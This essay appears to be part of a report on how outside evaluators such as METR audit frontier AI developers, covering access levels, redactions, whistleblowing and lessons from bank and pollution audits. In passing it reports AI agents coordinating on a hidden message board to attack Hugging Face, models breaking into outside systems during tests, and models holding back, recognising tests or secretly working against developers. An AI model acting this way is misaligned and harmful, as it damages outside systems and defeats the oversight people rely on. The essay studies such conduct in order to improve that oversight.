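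Lawsuits can force companies to hand over private messages that they would not have disclosed voluntarily. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". Three weeks later, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote privately to Elon Musk and other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

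The email was much better evidence of what OpenAI would do, though the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since OpenAI could encourage publication in 2015 and still plan to stop later. The company initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2023 it released GPT-4 without revealing the model's size or training method. An outsider who had seen the email in 2016 could have forecast that OpenAI would become less open.

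Outsiders could not read the email until OpenAI published it in March 2024, a year after releasing GPT-4 and after Musk had sued the company for abandoning its original mission. OpenAI published it because it showed that Musk had agreed with the plan. Each side in a lawsuit picks the messages that help its case, so outsiders get a biased sample even when every message is genuine. A court can order wider disclosure, but judges often keep trade secrets sealed. Eadicicco and Duffy report that the statute of limitations barred Musk's suit and that his lawyer planned to appeal.

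Old messages are still useful for learning how a company makes decisions. If its leaders have repeatedly planned to abandon a public position once it becomes inconvenient, forecasters should give their current public positions less weight. Forecasters should be careful about doing this when a company's leaders have changed, as most of OpenAI's have since 2016.

### How often do employees speak up?

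Employees can reveal plans that haven't yet produced a building, a contract or a lawsuit. They have often exposed wrongdoing in other industries. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Financial rewards made a big difference. In healthcare, where US law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Speaking up was risky. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. In later work, the same economists estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, so an auditor shouldn't treat a lack of whistleblowers as evidence that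 nothing is wrong.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Contractors don't get these protections, and the law doesn't specifically protect someone who takes the same concern to a journalist or an independent evaluator.

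Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have also applied to violations of the AI Act. They cover contractors and former staff as well as employees, and sometimes protect people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, where European protections may be hard to rely on.

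Neither law provides a reward for whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. An employee could therefore receive a large award for proving that a developer misled its investors about safety, but might get nothing for exposing an equally serious danger that the company had never discussed with investors.

Companies can also use money to keep people quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. This made the agreement a deep secret, because outsiders who heard no criticism from former staff had no reason to suspect a contract was the cause. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would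 not take away their shares.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI had begun a leak inquiry after a September article about Astra. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans.

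OpenAI's security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI suspected them of sharing details of its models' internal designs.

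In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the press leak and say that they worked within the company's norms at the time. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations.

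*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) prints OpenAI's response in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied that it had ever dismissed them or anyone else for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

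Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI hasn't made its evidence public, partly because it normally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers say nobody gave them a written explanation. The disappearing messages may have been the best evidence of what the researchers shared, but their deletion doesn't prove that anyone leaked a secret. Both accounts could also be partly true, since all three researchers could have raised legitimate concerns and broken a confidentiality rule.

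SB 53 may not help outsiders much. It could protect a warning Korbak gave his managers, if he had reasonable cause to think the danger met the law's standard and if he could link the warning to his dismissal. It wouldn't protect messages to an outside researcher in the same way.

The dismissals will probably make other employees more cautious, whichever account is right. Wang wrote on X that she was worried staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If she is right, auditors will hear less about plans that exist only in internal discussions, such as a new design that would make a model harder to monitor, and they can't get that information from satellites or share filings. If auditors hear fewer concerns from OpenAI's staff after October 2026, it could therefore mean that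 the company has fewer problems or that its employees have become less willing to talk about them.

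## How much access does an evaluator need?

An evaluator can learn what people discuss inside a company only if the company or someone who works there allows it. Companies now give some evaluators access, but how much varies widely. Some evaluators get a few days to query a model before its release, while others interview staff and read internal forecasts. Access can be technical (the model and its training records) or organisational (the company's documents, staff, meetings and plans).

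### Querying, inspecting and retraining a model

The most basic technical access is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends a model questions and reads its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a commercial model's filters can hide what the model is capable of, so a helpful-only version gives a better idea. The company may also show the evaluator the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps the evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back.

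Rare behaviour is hard to find by querying a model. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Grey-box access, which reveals some of the numbers inside the model, can help. For example, if a company shares the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, an evaluator can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

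White-box access gives an evaluator access to everything inside the model. The evaluator can study the model's activations (the numbers it computes while working on a question) and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing requests, so it helps show what the company, or someone who stole the model, could get it to do.

Training records can show where a model's behaviour came from. After the Hugging Face attack, METR argued that outside investigators should be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggested ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Training records can also be evidence about the company. If they showed that the company had noticed the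 same problem in three earlier models and carried on each time, a forecaster should expect it to do so again.

Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments take more than 20 working days. An evaluator with several weeks can design tests for a particular model and rerun the ones that go wrong.

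### Documents, staff and plans

Even an evaluator that had retrained a model and read all its training records wouldn't know when the company planned to release it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Auditors who sit in on meetings can also learn which options the company nearly chose, which minutes often leave out.

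The table matches each kind of access to choices that it could help an evaluator forecast.

| Access | What the evaluator can learn | Choices it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Querying the model** | Which dangerous tasks it can do | Releasing the model, restricting it or adding filters |
| **Seeing its reasoning** | Whether it holds back or recognises tests | Repeating the tests before release |
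| **Inspecting its internals** | Rare or hidden behaviour | Delaying a model over a problem that ordinary tests missed |
| **Retraining it** | What it could do after small changes | Giving a modified version to staff or selected customers |
| **Reading training records** | How the company handled earlier problems | Pausing or continuing the next training run |
| **Reading documents and plans** | Budgets, launch dates and draft policies | Starting a training run, using a model internally or rewriting a rule |
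| **Meeting staff** | Who makes the decision and who disagrees | Changing or dropping a plan |

Technical access is most useful when a company's decision depends on a test result, as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview did. But if an evaluator discovers a dangerous ability that the company doesn't know about, the evaluator can't expect the company to delay the model without being told.

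### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, based on how far evaluators can see into the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have:

- **Access Level 1** combines black-box access with minimal information. It might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
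- **Access Level 2** combines grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
- **Access Level 3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a much larger jump in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluator's results.

Brundage and colleagues instead rank audits by how much confidence people can have in the findings. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, it sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, it makes even fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, it can rule out deception by the company about anything important.

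In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best that existing audits had achieved. They recommended it for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. They also wanted auditors to conduct new reviews after major changes, check slow-moving things such as safety culture periodically, and use software to monitor a company's public models continuously.

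An evaluator can have excellent access to a model and still provide little assurance about the company. For example, it might have full white-box access but only the company's word that staff use the same model. The assurance levels are therefore more relevant than the access levels to forecasting a company's choices. An auditor that trusts a company can largely accept its launch plan as stated, but otherwise it needs to compare the plan with something harder to fake, such as records of how the company is using its chips.

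### What METR found as its access grew

METR has published more than any other evaluator about what it saw inside frontier developers. The table lists its main risk reviews and assessments from October 2025 to November 2026.

| Subject | What METR could see | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models** | The full report, an internal review of it, sample test data, written answers and one staff interview | 20 August to 28 October 2025 |
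| **Automated research, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report** | Some unpublished evidence, partly from other projects | Review published 8 May 2026 |
| **AI agents inside four companies** | Their best internal models, with raw reasoning, and unpublished information about monitoring | 16 February to 16 March 2026 |
| **Misaligned models, in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report** | Only the internal version of the report | Review published 20 October 2026 |
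| **The pace of Anthropic's research, and the part of the August report about it** | Scores for unreleased models, computing use, staff surveys, internal forecasts and about 15 interviews | Several months, to 5 November 2026 |

In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that it hadn't trained its models in ways that would make their reasoning misleading. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

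METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one. That employee's account broadly matched the answers. If one in ten knowledgeable employees would recognise a particular answer as wrong, interviewing one of them at random has a 10% chance of exposing the error, and interviewing fifteen has a 79% chance. But Anthropic had asked for volunteers, who might be unusually critical or loyal.

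METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but warned that its review process wouldn't have been robust against a developer that tried to game it. Anthropic's corrected answer shows that questions can uncover an honest mistake, but a dishonest company could have repeated its first answer.

An evaluator's requests can also lead a company to find problems that its own searches missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found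 no others as serious.

METR's May 2026 review was more critical. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim, because its own tests and other evidence suggested that the model couldn't automate research in any key field. But a company that bases a correct conclusion on a poor survey may keep using the survey and fail to notice when the conclusion stops being true. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR judged that this speedup was probably happening at Anthropic.

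For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. It expected small rogue deployments, which it already considered plausible, to become substantially harder to stop within months. Any company could drop out without METR telling the public, so readers don't know whether any did. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its assessment. A forecaster could therefore use the report to estimate the risk at frontier developers in general, but not to decide which of the four was most likely to have an accident.

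METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time testing how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses at both, according to METR's *Updates*.

More recent reviews haven't always had deeper access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They read the internal report but saw none of the underlying evidence as part of the review. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

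### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR saw much more when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

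People who read only the public version could easily have thought Anthropic was well short of two. If an estimate of 1.97 had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. The chance would be somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with the private report would have been better able to predict when Anthropic would acknowledge crossing it.

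In a separate assessment, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although it thought other causes had probably been important in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible.

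In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that including the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) He points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

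Even this access left important gaps. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, and another month of work might have changed it again.

The public learned much less than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say which important conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but other forecasters can't check how it interpreted that evidence. METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

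### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but for a much shorter time. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at the company. After they asked questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

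The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. By the third visit they had about 1,300, covering most of the agents that had used a shared message board to plan it. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

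Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about six days to read a million tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes several mistakes these agents made. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third didn't make clear that an attacking agent's behaviour had been malicious. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

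After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so the investigators couldn't question it or check whether it would behave the same way in other situations. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's own investigation, its fixes and the quality of its safeguards from their review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their analysis ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, which covered a longer period.

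The excluded subjects were the most important ones for forecasting OpenAI's conduct. The investigators could explain how the agents had cooperated, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI would stop a similar test sooner next time. OpenAI's decision to invite the investigators back is modest evidence that it would cooperate with another investigation. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from cooperating had influenced some of its judgements about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

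### Can evaluators see secrets safely?

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator with grey-box access could work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Someone who had fine-tuned a model and studied its safety filters would know a lot about how to get around them. An evaluator that works for several developers could also accidentally pass ideas from one to another.

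Thieves could target the evaluator as well. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public servers. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained. The theft of a key to an unreleased model could have done much more damage.

Developers can reduce these risks with structured access, in which they keep the model on their own computers and let evaluators use selected tools through a controlled connection. They can also give evaluators temporary accounts, record which files they open and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Other industries already use many of these safeguards, but developers need staff to run them.

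Some proposed tools would reveal even less. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run an agreed test without exposing all the data to its users. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement mathematically without revealing the information behind it. A developer might one day use one to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without showing anyone its code. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

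Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. The investigation at OpenAI is a reason for caution, because the analysis agents there sometimes left out the most important facts. An auditor that could read only the summary would be even less likely to notice such omissions, and would also have to trust whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions.

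None of these designs can make an evaluator forget how a training method works, but many forecasts don't require that knowledge. To predict when staff will get a new model, for example, an evaluator mainly needs the planned date, the tests that could delay it and conversations with the people responsible. A company could safely provide most of this in a supervised room. The evaluator doesn't need a copy of the model's weights or the details of the training method.

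Forecasting the pace of AI research is harder to separate from trade secrets, because the evaluator has to understand what is causing the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

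This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to keep it from everyone outside the company except METR. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena it. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a redacted version of an audit while giving the full report to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Regulators who received the full report and kept it secure could question METR's interpretation and act on it without competitors seeing the details.

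## Who should control an auditor's appointment, pay and publications?

A regulator that received METR's full report would still depend on an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year in profit from one developer, and a critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. Publishing the report would then cost the evaluator, on average, $800,000 of next year's profit. Publishing would cost it nothing if someone other than the developer awarded the contract and the fee was the same whatever the report said.

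### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that this matters comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

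The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

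Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of factories just below the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously good, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was complying. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

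Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four parts contributed, because they introduced all four together. They expect the parts to depend on each other, because random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and repeat checks are a weak incentive if factories can still seek out lenient auditors. Some false reporting also continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of factories as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

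### Would the same system work for AI?

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but there are only a handful of frontier developers and not many more evaluators that can assess them. Random assignment might send experts in biological weapons to examine a company's cybersecurity, or send the same evaluator to two competitors, and both would worry about their secrets.

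Repeat checks would also be harder for AI evaluations. A Gujarat audit team could visit up to 15 factories three times a year and measure about nine pollutants each time, for a total of roughly 400 readings. Checking 20% of them gives 80 comparisons, enough to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. An AI evaluator might publish three reports a year, and two honest experts could disagree about the judgement in each.

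The factories also had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. An AI developer may be able to ignore a critical report, in which case a more truthful auditor would improve outsiders' forecasts without changing what the company does.

But the conflict of interest is probably worse in AI. A Gujarat auditor that lost one factory could find another, while an evaluator that fell out with Anthropic or OpenAI would lose a large part of its market. Some parts of the reform would also work with only a few companies. For example, developers could pay fixed fees into a common fund, and a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests.

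American financial regulators considered a similar reform after the 2008 crisis, when critics accused credit rating agencies of inflating ratings for the banks that paid them. Three agencies dominated that market, so it resembled AI evaluation more than Gujarat's audit market did. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

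### What resident bank examiners notice

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, though, a bank can't choose its examiners, dismiss them or limit their visit to an agreed topic. Banks do pay for some of this supervision, but such payments are less of a problem when the company can't negotiate them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, charges them fees based mainly on their size.

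Closer supervision seems to make banks more careful. The Federal Reserve pays extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank near the top of one district can get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks lower in another. The economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used this difference to study the effects of supervision. They found that banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

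In 1983, a regional supervisor of American savings banks moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its experienced staff stayed behind. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the savings banks it supervised then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and that more of them failed.

Inspectors can also find losses that a bank would rather not acknowledge. Andrea Passalacqua and three colleagues found that Italian banks reclassified more loans as bad after an inspection. This is encouraging for AI evaluators, since a developer may also have evidence of a problem it hasn't acknowledged. But these studies measure the effects of more supervision, not of stationing supervisors permanently inside a bank.

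Even a large resident team can miss a serious problem. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in one office lost over $6 billion in the "London Whale" case. A Senate investigation found that the office had broken its own risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank had stopped sending some of the office's regular reports, and the examiners hadn't asked about them.

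METR has six people at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The London Whale case suggests they should keep a list of the documents they expect to receive, so that they notice when one stops arriving.

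Working inside a company can also make examiners too sympathetic to it, which economists call capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. Her secret recordings of many meetings show at least some colleagues reluctant to confront the bank.

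An examiner's strictness also depends on which authority sends them. Many American banks alternate between federal and state supervisors on a fixed schedule, so Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. They attributed the difference mainly to the states' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to their having fewer resources.

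Banks can sometimes exploit differences in how strict supervisors are. In March 2007 Countrywide, then a giant mortgage lender, changed its legal form to move from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to a supervisor with a more lenient reputation. Congress later abolished that supervisor. AI developers could do the same under any system that let them choose among several approved auditors.

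### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new arrangements on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.

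METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

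Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. To see why this matters, suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance of finding a serious problem. The company would redact four out of five such findings, and would redact something harmless from half of the reports that found no serious problem.

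When a report mentions no serious problem and readers can't tell whether anything was redacted, there is still a 26% chance that the evaluator found one. If the evaluator has to disclose redactions, that chance falls to zero when nothing was redacted and rises to 41% when something was. Readers learn even more if the evaluator can also call a redaction unjustified.

These terms came out of a negotiation. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. An evaluator as prominent as METR can bargain like this, but a newer one would probably have to accept terms closer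 to SecureBio's.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different task. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on a broader study of the company's monitoring, but they haven't settled the study's scope.

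Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms the evaluators have described in most detail.

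| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exceptions | Code, data, training results and models needed to test agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| **Staff it can talk to** | Employees may treat it like a colleague | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
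| **What the company can redact** | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **What it can say about redactions** | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also request delays before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors may learn about a problem with an internal model months before the public does, if the public ever does. The ban on publishing internal-model results keeps outsiders from seeing the evidence that would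 be most useful for forecasting OpenAI's next release.

Transluce has kept some useful rights. It will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends. OpenAI says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but if it rejected an unusually critical researcher on one of these grounds, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was genuine.

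### Statements that need OpenAI's confirmation

Apollo faces an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. According to Mowshowitz's account of the terms, it must either establish the finding independently or have OpenAI formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it found. But if the engineer says that managers are thinking of skipping a test before the next launch, there may be no record, and Apollo would have to ask the company to confirm an embarrassing plan. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes plans harder to report than past events.

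OpenAI also learns about some of the conversations. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. An employee with a serious concern might still hesitate, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October over their contacts with outsiders.

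The November terms are more open than OpenAI's earlier ones in at least one respect. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and gave the company a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the two evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They had expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and Apollo's and Transluce's agreements suggest they were right.

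### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's statement is better evidence than the complaints of OpenAI's critics, because Transluce has agreed to the terms and has no obvious reason to make them sound worse than they are.

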